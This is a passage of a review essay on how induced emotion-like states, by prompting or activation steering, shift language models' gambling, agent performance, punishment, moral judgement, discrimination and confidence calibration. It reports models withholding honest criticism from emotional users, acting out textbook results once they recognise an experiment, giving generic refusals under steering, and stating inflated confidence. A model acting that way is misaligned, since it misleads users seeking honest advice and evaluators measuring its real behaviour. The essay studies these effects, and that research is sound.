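Ho and colleagues used the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists introduced in 1994 to study poor decisions after damage to part of the frontal cortex. The player starts with a loan of $2,000, picks cards from four decks for 100 rounds, and must learn from the results how the decks differ. Decks A and B pay $100 per card, but their penalties make them lose money in the long run. Decks C and D pay only $50 per card but make money in the long run because their penalties are smaller. Penalties are frequent and small in A and C, and rare and large in B and D.

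The score is the number of cards from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. A player who takes 14 good cards and 6 bad ones in a block of 20 rounds scores 8. In a 2008 experiment with people, happy players improved sharply in the early rounds and sad players improved more gradually.

To induce an emotion, Ho and colleagues had each model write a scene of about 100 words that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming it. They presented the scene as the model's answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?" and then started the game. To check the induction, they had language models rate the valence and arousal of the scenes. The rating prompt asked for the emotion expressed in the text, so the ratings confirm the emotional tone of the scenes but do not show that the model playing the game was in a corresponding state.

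The researchers tested three kinds of agent. The Query agent receives a list of its past choices and their results. The ReAct agent also writes brief reasoning before each choice. The Reflexion agent keeps a brief memory of its strategy and revises it as it plays. Of the three, the Reflexion agent learned at the pace closest to people's. The researchers ran each kind of agent on four open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, and used 18 random seeds for every configuration. The angry and neutral versions faced the same payoffs for each seed.

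Ho and colleagues found no stable average effect of emotion. In their detailed comparison of anger with the neutral condition, only two of 48 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. However, they ran only 18 games per condition. Even the difference for Llama 3.1 8B as a Reflexion agent, which made an average profit of 33% in the neutral condition and 13% under anger, was not significant. Anger lowered the average profit in ten of the 12 combinations of model and agent, so a modest harmful effect remains possible, although these combinations are not fully independent tests.

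After a null result, the researchers searched for more specific effects of anger. When GPT-oss-20b started badly as a Reflexion agent, it recovered less well under anger. Anger also made Qwen2.5 7B, as a Query agent, settle on one deck about 11 rounds sooner, but it made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Because the effects on settling go in opposite directions and the search followed a null result, these findings are better treated as hypotheses to test in a new experiment.

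### Prompting, steering and reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on single decisions. Their main model was Qwen3 4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They either prompted it to simulate a feeling or steered it along an emotion direction.

One test offered a choice between a sure amount S and a gamble with probability p of winning G. The gamble's advantage in expected value is ΔEV = pG − S. The researchers described the model's choices with the curve

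P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔEV + b))

Here τ is how strongly the model responds to the payoffs, and b is its tendency to gamble regardless of them. Suppose it can choose $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, so ΔEV is $5. With τ = 1 and b = 0, it gambles 99% of the time. If b falls to −5, it gambles half the time, and the gamble must be better before the rate returns to 99%. If τ falls to 0.1 instead, it gambles 62% of the time, but it also accepts 38% of gambles that are $5 worse than the sure amount. An emotion could therefore make a model more cautious by lowering b, or less responsive to the payoffs by lowering τ.

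Without an induced emotion, Qwen3 nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. When the prompt specified even mild fear, it never gambled. Steering it towards fear reduced gambling more gradually, and the model still responded to the payoffs. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports a comparable shift in how a model that reads images decides whether something is a hazard.

The two methods also differed on other decisions.

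| Decision and induced emotion | Usual finding in people | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount or gamble, fear | Fewer gambles | Almost no gambles | Fewer gambles |
| Known or unknown odds, sadness | Less avoidance of unknown odds | More avoidance | Less avoidance |
| Even chance of a gain or a loss, fear | Losses count for more | Rejects every gamble | Demands a larger gain |
| Welfare payments, anger | Lower payments | No consistent change | Higher payments |
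| Welfare payments, sadness | Higher payments | No consistent change | Higher payments |
| Judging by stereotypes, anger | More stereotyping | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Steering looks more human-like in several rows, but Tak and colleagues describe its effects as smaller and less reliable. As people tend to do, Qwen3 also rejected more unfair offers under sadness and disgust, gave away more money under sadness, and recommended harsher punishment under anger.

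Reasoning made the models' preferences more consistent, but it also made their decisions more sensitive to the induced emotion. Without reasoning, steering often changed little beyond a model's tone.

The written reasoning suggests how this could happen. Under prompting, its tone stays calm and it uses the emotion as a premise. In the paper's illustration, the model concludes that it should gamble, then adds, "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". Under steering, the reasoning becomes agitated. In both cases, longer reasoning contains more text for the emotion to shape, and the model's final choice may follow from that text.

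Researchers could test this by giving the steered model's text to an unsteered copy of the model and asking only for the final choice, as Berg and Kaiser did for the choice between zones.

### An agent with three parts

Each decision in *Sparks of Rationality* stands alone, but an agent's decisions build on one another, so a small early shift could grow or disappear. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10. The agent had a planner, a decider that checked plans and picked the final answer, and an executor that carried out the steps.

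In tests that varied each dimension separately, the agent completed the most tasks at slightly negative valence (−3), slightly raised arousal (+3) and slightly raised dominance (+3). These settings improved success over the neutral setting by 16.0%, 16.7% and 28.0% respectively. The planner and decider changed most. For example, a valence of −3 raised the rate of workable plans by 33.2%, while a valence of +6 made the agent revise its plans 23.2% less often. The executor changed least, probably because it mainly used tools. The best setting also depended on the task. When the model answered reasoning questions by itself, slightly positive valence helped most.

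Sun and colleagues compare this pattern with the inverted U from human psychology, in which performance peaks at moderate arousal. A more mundane explanation is that their steering vector gets longer towards either end of the scale, and a large enough disturbance in any direction will hurt performance. Picking the best of several settings after seeing the results also exaggerates the gain over the neutral setting.

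The researchers ran a control that partly answers the first objection. Accuracy on logic questions varied by 34.1% along the valence scale but by only 3.4% when they steered with randomly chosen features. Disruption alone therefore doesn't explain the logic result, though they did not run this control on the agent.

In their safety tests, the risk of unsafe output fell by 68.3% at a dominance of +6, but the model also gave many more generic refusals, so it may have been safer partly because it answered fewer requests.

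### Paying to punish unfairness

The experiments described so far impose an emotion from outside. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested whether a model's own reaction to an event guides what it does. In their game, one player divides 30 points with another. An observer, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, can give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's share to zero. People who give up points are enforcing fairness, often because they are angry.

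The observers were 1,017 people and four older models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with one human participant's profile. After seeing the division, every observer rated their own valence and arousal numerically.

Models punished more than people did. They punished a 16 to 14 split almost as severely as a 20 to 10 split, and the cost of punishing affected their choices less. Among unfair splits, punishment was more likely when the rated valence was more unpleasant, with a correlation of −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.19 for people.

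A common cause could explain much of that correlation. A more unequal split can both lower the rating and justify punishment, and the correlation is adjusted for the price but not for the inequality. The profiles could also contribute to the correlation, because they included the participant's sensitivity to injustice. Any anger would also come from the case being judged, so the experiment cannot show whether it would carry over to an unrelated case.

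Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some observers did not rate their emotions. Models punished more often when they had to give ratings, and this effect was larger than in people for every model except o3-mini. The researchers regard this as causal evidence that models use emotion-like states to make decisions.

But the experiment changed only the question asked and did not manipulate the emotion itself. Asking a model about its feelings may cue it to treat them as relevant. To test whether any rating task would have the same effect, the researchers had some people solve a maths problem on the same kind of grid, and people punished more after rating their emotions. Models would need the same comparison, and another in which they rate how someone else would feel. If rating someone else's feelings raised punishment just as much, the model's own state would probably not be the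 cause.

Whatever the explanation, this result makes self-report even less suitable for checking whether an induction worked, because asking the model how it feels before it decides can change the decision.

### When the emotion belongs to someone else

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) attributed emotions to the person being judged. They added a feeling to short accounts of contested actions, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models then rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7.

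Positive emotions usually raised the rating. Negative ones lowered it in five of the seven models. The average changes were +1.21 and −1.15 in Qwen3 8B, but only +0.12 and −0.24 in GPT-5.1. Another test used matched claims, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, or because the speaker cheated on him. Adding an emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in 3% to 20% of these sets, depending on the model and emotion.

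Remorse in the text made the models more lenient, and relief could make them harsher. If a gloomy mood had spread from the text to the models, any negative emotion would have made them harsher. The results make sense if the models treat the emotion as evidence about the narrator, since someone who feels remorse has admitted a fault and someone who feels relief may have expected to be caught.

Human ratings rose slightly with both kinds of emotion, so Saim and Jiang call the difference from human judgement an alignment gap. But they had only four raters, and nearly all of the rise with negative emotions came from one of them.

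*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) concerns the user's emotion rather than the model's. The researchers measured sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, by showing seven models the same post twice, once as a stranger's account and once as the user's own message. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury to convict. One model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but when the juror was the user, it said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

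Even with no emotion in the context, models withheld between 27.7% and 46.3% of their critical judgements when they spoke to the person concerned. Adding to the system prompt that the user had recently felt an emotion raised this share by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points. When the posts were unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed with the stranger often took no position with an emotional user.

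These results matter for anyone who asks a chatbot for honest advice during a difficult time. Li and colleagues measured only the model's replies, so the results do not show that it has an affect-like state. A model can represent that the user is lonely and follow a learned rule about tact without its own valence changing. The user's joy also increased the withholding, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether the user's emotion is positive or negative.

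A further test could distinguish tact from an affect-like state. After the user mentions feeling lonely, the model would judge a stranger's conduct in a document in which the user has no stake. Tact would be enough to explain greater leniency towards the user alone. An affect-like state would be more plausible if the model also became more lenient towards the stranger and a valence probe's readings on neutral text had shifted before the judgement.

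### Why the results disagree

Some inductions may be too weak to have a large effect. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put an emotional sentence in the user's voice before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed close to its usual level, though it varied more on questions about social situations. Strengthening "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made only a modest further difference on medical questions.

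The effect of an emotion prompt may depend on whose emotion it describes and what the model is told to do with it. Zhao and colleagues attributed the emotion to the user and found little change. Ho and colleagues attributed it to the model, as a remark about its day, and also found little change on average. Tak and colleagues told the model to simulate the feeling, and it stopped gambling altogether. The tasks and models also differed, but one would expect this pattern if the models were mostly following an instruction.

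Model differences explain some of the disagreement. In the moral-judgement experiment, GPT-5.1 changed far less than the small models. Most of the gambling and steering results come from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, partly because steering requires access to the activations. These results are therefore a poor guide to how today's strongest models would behave. The effect of reasoning also varies. It could help a model act out an emotion when the prompt asks for one, and dismiss the emotion as irrelevant when the prompt does not.

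In repeated tasks, unlike single decisions, an agent sees the results of its earlier choices. An angry agent that favours a bad deck in the Iowa game soon sees its losses, and after 40 rounds the scene meant to anger it is a small part of the context. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, steered their agent throughout, so its state could not fade. An experimenter could test whether feedback or fading removes the effect of anger by repeating the emotional scene every 20 rounds. If the effect then persisted, the influence of the original scene had probably faded. If the effect still disappeared, feedback would be the better explanation.

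Role-play is the hardest explanation to exclude. Ho and colleagues recount that in 2023, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that inducing anxiety in a model changed how it explored its options in a simple game and made its answers more biased. The model could have produced these results through role-play, because training data contains a great deal of text about how anxious people are supposed to behave.

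Models can also often tell what an experiment is about. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) covers 576 simulations of social behaviour. Six recent models inferred the purpose from the instructions in 65.2% of cases, and in about 95% for bargaining games such as those in which a player accepts or rejects an unfair offer. However, the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can identify an experiment when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge.

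In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether language models act out experimental results they already know. One experiment was a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people often repeat a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt described this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group, even in the textbook version. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. Naming the experiment had no such effect on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. These results show that a model may act out a known result, but that this depends on the model and the effect being tested.

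Role-play and an affect-like state can occur together, since a model may use its fear direction to play a frightened character. Experimenters can still test whether the behaviour depends on what the model thinks frightened people do. They could invent a population in which fear makes people gamble more, describe it in the prompt, and then induce fear by steering alone. A model acting on its expectations should gamble more. If it still gambled less, by about as much as without the description, the expectation would not explain its caution.

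## Testing effects on discrimination and calibration

When an induced state changes how often a model gives some answer, it may have changed how well the model tells cases apart, or only how readily it gives that answer. Suppose an agent that reviews code rejects more programs after a run of failures. It could be better at telling faulty programs from sound ones, or just rejecting more of both. An experimenter who knows the right answer in every case can distinguish these two possibilities using signal detection theory, but not using accuracy.

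A state could also change an agent's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, without changing any of its answers.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory describes a judge who decides whether each case has some property, such as a fault. A yes is a hit if the case has the property and a false alarm if it doesn't. The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence and the judge says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Cases with the property produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold avoids every error.

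Let H be the share of cases with the property that receive a yes, and F the share of cases without it that receive a yes. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence in the two groups. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold for saying yes lies above the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative if the threshold lies below. A judge with a higher c needs more evidence before saying yes.

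Suppose the agent reviews 100 faulty and 100 sound programs. If it rejects 84 of the faulty ones and 16 of the sound ones, d′ is 2 and c is 0. If it later rejects 98 faulty and 50 sound programs, d′ is still about 2, but c has fallen to about −1. If it rejects 69 and 31, c is still 0, but d′ has halved to 1. Accuracy falls in both cases, but only the drop in d′ means the agent has become worse at recognising faults.

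### Fear steering and earthquake damage

*FearCaut-Qwen* used this method on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a vision-language model. The model first wrote a structured report on the damage visible in photographs of a building. It then used that report, similar past cases and a set of inspection rules to choose a green, yellow or red notice, with red meaning unsafe. The test contained 65 buildings, 37 of which should have received a red notice.

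The study derived the fear direction by contrasting photographs of frightening scenes with photographs of neutral ones. It first removed photographs of disasters, damaged buildings and similar subjects, so that the direction would not simply represent those subjects. It then added the direction to the activations at three late layers, scaled to about 7% of the activations' length.

Without steering, the model gave red notices to 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and to none of the other 28. A rate of zero has no finite z value, so the study added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The corrected rates are 10.5/38 = 0.276 for the unsafe buildings and 0.5/29 = 0.017 for the others, with z values of −0.59 and −2.12. This gives a d′ of 1.52 and a c of 1.35.

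With fear steering, the model gave 38 red notices, 28 to unsafe buildings and 10 to other buildings. The corrected hit rate is 0.750 and the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.362, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.16.

| Condition | Hits (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
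| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

By these measures, the steered model caught more hazards because it issued red notices on less evidence, not because it recognised damage better. In signal detection theory this is a more liberal criterion, although it is more cautious about safety. The model's accuracy at classing buildings as red or not red still rose from 58% to 71%, because the original criterion was so strict. Someone who saw only the accuracy might wrongly conclude that fear had improved the model's ability to recognise damage.

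The controls suggest that the choice of direction mattered, not just the disturbance. A random direction of the same length added only two hits, which could easily be chance, and a happiness direction added one. The study tested only one random direction at this dose, but five more at twice the dose. Those five raised the hit rate by at most 11 percentage points, compared with 62 for the fear direction.

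It is much less clear whether fear steering harmed discrimination. The baseline d′ depends heavily on the correction for zero false alarms. With one false alarm at baseline, the same calculation would give 1.03, exactly the value under fear steering. The change in the criterion is more robust, because the baseline c would still have been 1.11. The sample is also small, so the usual large-sample formula gives a margin of about ±0.65 around the steered d′. Testing 500 buildings of each kind would narrow that to about ±0.16.

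The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. *FearCaut-Qwen* took the unsteered model's probabilities for red and lowered the threshold until the model gave 38 red notices, as many as under fear steering. If the theory's assumptions held exactly, d′ would have stayed at 1.52, but it fell to 0.53. At the same number of red notices, the steered model classified six more buildings correctly, with three more hits and three fewer false alarms. With only 65 buildings, this is weak evidence that steering improved discrimination, but it gives no sign that steering harmed it.

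The study also could not test whether the effect is specific to fear or whether negative valence in general might have the same effect. Every sadness dose tried in the positive direction made the model label nearly all the photographs in the emotion test as sad, which prevented a valid comparison with another unpleasant emotion.

#### A lower threshold or more alarming evidence

A fall in c could mean that the model lowered its threshold or that its estimate of danger rose by the same amount for every building, safe or unsafe. Both changes would produce the same counts.

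*FearCaut-Qwen* tested this by steering each stage separately. Steering only while the model wrote its damage report produced 94% of the increase in hits. When the study kept the report fixed and steered only the choice of notice, the model caught just one more unsafe building. Most of the change therefore arose while the model was describing the photographs, and the second stage acted on that description without being steered. Such a report could influence another agent in the same way, even if that agent's own state did not change.

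The average severity recorded in the reports rose both when the study added the fear direction and when it subtracted it, but the number of red notices rose in one case and fell in the other. Descriptions of worse damage therefore don't explain the changed decisions on their own, and it remains unclear which features of the reports do.

A lower criterion is not always a mistake. Missing an unsafe building may kill people, while closing a safe one may only require a second inspection, so a judge who weighs these consequences should flag buildings on fairly weak evidence. An incidental state is a concern because it moves the criterion for reasons unrelated to the cases or the consequences of errors. The new criterion happened to suit this experiment, in which most buildings were unsafe, but the same shift could do harm where hazards are rare.

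### Does the theory fit language models?

Signal detection theory is useful only if a change in bias moves the criterion, c, and leaves sensitivity, d′, roughly unchanged. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%, which should affect the criterion but not the ability to tell the texts apart.

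Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under both prompts, so the criterion could not move. Discrimination (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, though the change was reliable in 28 comparisons. The theory therefore fits approximately, and experimenters should be wary of interpreting small changes in d′. The order in which the prompt named the two answers also shifted the criterion, so a model's criterion varies with the prompt.

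Answers that hardly vary are a common problem. With the plain prompt, models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. Laubrock therefore used a graded score, the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and calculated

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here, AUROC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of about 1. AUROC needs no threshold and avoids most of the problems that zero counts cause. It would also suit the data from *FearCaut-Qwen*, which computed a probability for each notice.

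The graded score also gave some d′ values below zero. On short chat messages, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81, meaning that human messages tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI messages. A bias can't produce this, because it shifts every score equally. Probes separated the same messages with a median d′ of 1.35, so the information was available inside the models. Gemma's answers relied on the wrong cues, such as long words and low readability, which it treated as signs of AI writing.

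An affect-like state could reduce d′ by degrading what the model represents about a case or by changing how the model turns that representation into an answer. To find out which, an experimenter could train a probe to detect the property being judged, such as whether a program is faulty, and compare the probe's performance with and without the induced state. If the probe did equally well but the answers got worse, the state would have affected how the model used the information.

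Laubrock's results also reveal a confound for experiments with emotional messages. An ideal judge told that the share had risen from 20% to 80% would raise every score by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Most base models shifted their scores by less than half that amount, but five of the six post-trained models shifted theirs by more, from 3.67 to 10.93 nats. An alarmed message from a colleague may imply that faults are common, and a post-trained model that overreacts to this hint could shift its criterion a long way without any affect-like state. Stating the true share of faulty cases in every condition would reduce this problem.

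### Measuring calibration

A judge can separate cases well and still misstate how sure it is. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The Brier score instead compares each confidence rating f with the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

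Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f_i − o_i)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and rates its confidence at 90% every time. Its ECE is 0.20. If it lowers every rating to 70%, the ECE falls to zero, but the ratings still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose it rates 60 answers at 90%, of which 54 are right, and the other 40 at 40%, of which 16 are right. Its ECE is again zero, but its ratings now help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

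| Ratings for 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 60 at 90%, 40 at 40% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

In this table, AUROC measures how well the ratings separate the model's own right answers from its wrong ones, with ties counting as half. Distinguishing faulty programs from sound ones is a different ability.

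ECE and the Brier score can also rank interventions differently in practice. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two small models to a few components, mostly in the middle and late layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing these components' output with a fixed average cut ECE on factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. Subtracting a confidence direction at moderate strength gave a higher ECE than this (0.063) but a lower Brier score (0.146). One likely reason is that a fixed average removes the variation in these components' output between questions, making the confidence ratings more uniform.

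Most models are overconfident. A gloomy state that lowered all of an overconfident model's confidence ratings by the same amount would bring them closer to its accuracy. This would reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) without making the ratings any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence after success and failure

An agent that has just failed several times might reasonably become less confident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success,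 with earlier contracts and their outcomes still in its context.

Across 512 such series, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Both models are now several generations old. Every model tested still overestimated its chances after eight offers.

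A model can earn more by accepting fewer contracts, even if it gets no better at recognising tasks it can do. If it accepts half of the contracts and succeeds at 65% of those, it gains an average of $0.30 per accepted contract, or $0.15 per offer. Sonnet 3.5 in effect raised its criterion for accepting, and its acceptance rate fell much further than its stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues interpret the larger drop in acceptance as risk aversion.

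The model could start turning down offers without being in a state like human dejection, because a model that expects to succeed most of the time and then fails half the time should lower its estimate. Experimenters could test for an effect of affect by telling the model in advance that it can solve half of the tasks and that their order is random. Some series would still begin with more failures than others by chance. If the model's confidence in the ninth task then depended on how many early tasks it had failed, ordinary learning would be a weaker explanation.

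Barkan and colleagues also measured how confidence changed during long tasks. Ten models fixed bugs in real software and, after every tool call, estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. If setbacks steadily lowered an agent's confidence, these estimates should have fallen. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models raised their estimates quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. This is evidence against a strong build-up of pessimism in those models, at least in what they report. There could still have been a brief drop after each error that the averages don't show.

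#### A record of past mistakes

Unlike the contract experiment, where the past tasks resembled the next one, *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a record of performance on one kind of question changes a model's confidence on other kinds. Models answered 50 questions about common misconceptions, stated their confidence and received a score for each answer. An answer given at 90% confidence gained 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong. The researchers then placed the record of all 50 rounds before questions on academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics.

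| Model | ECE without record | ECE with record | AUROC without record | AUROC with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.558 | 0.651 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.721 | 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.684 |

The record reduced calibration error (ECE) in all four models. But in the two models that started with better AUROC, it made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right, which ECE alone would not have shown.

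The record included a running verdict on whether the model was overconfident, so the models may simply have followed that hint. Fang and colleagues did not set out to study affect, so they had no need to rule this out. An experiment on affect would need one version without the verdict and another that presented the same record as a different model's results, as in the proposed test with random failures.

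### Own answers and assigned characters

Labelling an answer as the model's own can change the model's confidence in it, even when nothing has gone wrong. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions. For each question, they inserted each of the four possible answers, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

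The models gave answers higher confidence ratings when the answers were labelled as the model's own than when they were labelled as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. For GPT-5.2 it was 8 to 22 points. Only one of four options can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. They totalled 198% to 315% for answers labelled as the model's own, and 135% to 243% for those labelled as the user's.

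The models had not chosen these answers, so the difference can't come from a memory of having worked them out. But the wording may have contributed, because the researchers' request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

Ownership seems to matter more here than in Berg and Kaiser's experiment, where Maya's visits had about as much effect as the model's own, though the models and tasks were different. A study that compares an agent's own failures with someone else's therefore has to measure confidence in the same answers, with the same wording and stated author. Otherwise the agent's ordinary overconfidence in its own answers could hide a drop in confidence after failure, or be mistaken for an effect of the failures.

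Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-training raised expected calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points when they read confidence from the answer probabilities. Anyone who compares the effect of a state across training checkpoints should first measure each checkpoint's calibration without the state.

Personality prompts come closer to affect, because neuroticism, one of the standard traits, is a tendency towards negative emotion. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five older models judge how relevant passages were to search queries and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Ten prompts each assigned a high or low level of one of five traits, and an eleventh condition assigned none.

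High neuroticism made the models less confident in their wrong judgements, but it tended to do the same for their right ones. This looks like a general drop in confidence, as in the example where every rating falls from 90% to 70%. The drop also follows directly from the instructions, which described an anxious person and told the model not to hesitate to voice insecurity. The study did not measure whether the models' internal states changed.

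Chen and colleagues obtained the best overall confidence scores with prompts for low conscientiousness, such as a relaxed attitude to planning. Their score combines low confidence in wrong answers with high confidence in right ones, which differs from calibration. If a model gives every answer the same rating p, the score is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% whatever the model's accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% scores 0.42, but it would score 0.50 by always saying 50%. A prompt that only moved an overconfident model's ratings towards the middle could therefore score well.

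### Affect and calibration together

Very little published work tests affect and calibration together. *FearCaut-Qwen* induced a fear-like state but reported calibration only for unsteered runs. Barkan and colleagues measured confidence after failure but not the models' internal states. Han and colleagues found that models expressed more uncertainty when steered towards the punished end of the welfare axis. This does not show whether steering improved or worsened calibration, because more uncertainty could make an overconfident model better calibrated.

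Fixing the answers in advance would make a cleaner test. Researchers would first collect a model's answers to 1,000 questions with no induced state. In fresh copies of the model, they would then induce a negative or neutral state through an unrelated event, use a probe to confirm that the states differed, and ask the model to rate its confidence in each stored answer. Because the answers could not change, any change in ECE, Brier score or AUROC would come from the confidence ratings.

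The questions should include some on which the model is underconfident, if researchers can find enough of them. A state that only lowered the model's confidence ratings would reduce ECE on questions where the model was overconfident and increase it on questions where the model was underconfident. A state that made the model worse at recognising its own mistakes would lower AUROC on both kinds of question.

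If the researchers induced the negative state by steering instead, the steering might lower the model's confidence directly. Zhao and colleagues lowered stated confidence by steering along a direction built from confidence alone, and a negative valence direction may partly overlap with it. To check, the researchers could remove the overlap from the valence direction, rescale it to its original length and repeat the test. If confidence no longer fell, the original steering had probably acted on confidence directly rather than through a negative state.

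## Telling the three sources apart in one study

Most tests proposed so far deal with one source at a time. To compare the sources directly, a study has to vary all three while using the same model, text and measures. The following design illustrates such a study, but no one has run it.

### The design

The design extends the proposed test in which an agent correctly requests 20 files and the log shows each result only as "K7" or "Q2". Each log has 15 of one code and five of the other. The instructions define which code means success, so the same log can record a good run or a bad one. The experimenters give the log to fresh copies of a post-trained model and tell some copies that they made the requests and others that another agent did. The files go into an archive, so the results never affect a copy's later work.

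Crossing outcome with authorship gives four conditions. A fifth uses a neutral log with the same codes, but the instructions define them as two storage rooms. This log must be as long as the others because even neutral extra text can hurt performance, as the inserted turns did in the household tasks.

All of these logs contain flat comments such as "Sending the next request." In a sixth condition, the log of another agent's failed run contains distressed comments of the same length, such as "I can't get anything right today." Without this condition, the study could not detect emotion passing from another agent, because the other logs contain no emotional language.

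Every copy then reads the same description of a bridge while a probe measures valence. Afterwards, each copy reviews a short program from an unrelated project. The experimenters test both the base and post-trained versions of the model. Both versions receive the material as a plain document because a base model can't reliably follow a chat, and the post-trained version also receives it as a chat.

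The table shows how valence readings should compare with the reading after the neutral log if only one source were at work.

| Only source at work | Own success | Own failure | Other's success | Other's failure | Other's failure, distressed comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing state from training | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Another agent's emotion | Same | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
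| The agent's own outcomes | Higher | Lower | Same | Same | Same |

Post-training could also make the model prone to react to failure, in which case the pretrained and post-trained versions would react differently. If failure lowered the probe's reading equally in both, pretraining would be enough to explain the reaction. If it lowered the reading only in the post-trained version, post-training probably produced or strengthened the reaction. The drop after failure is a better guide than the overall level of the reading, because post-training can shift a probe's zero point for reasons unrelated to affect.

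Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the post-trained version's readings, in standard deviations from the neutral log, are +0.2 after its own success and −0.6 after its own failure, but +0.1 and −0.3 when another agent made the requests. The gap between success and failure is 0.8 for its own requests and 0.4 for the other agent's. Half of the response therefore depends on authorship, and the other half occurs regardless of which agent made the requests. If the gap in the base version were 0.4 in both cases, post-training would have added the part that depends on authorship.

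### Results that would leave the source open

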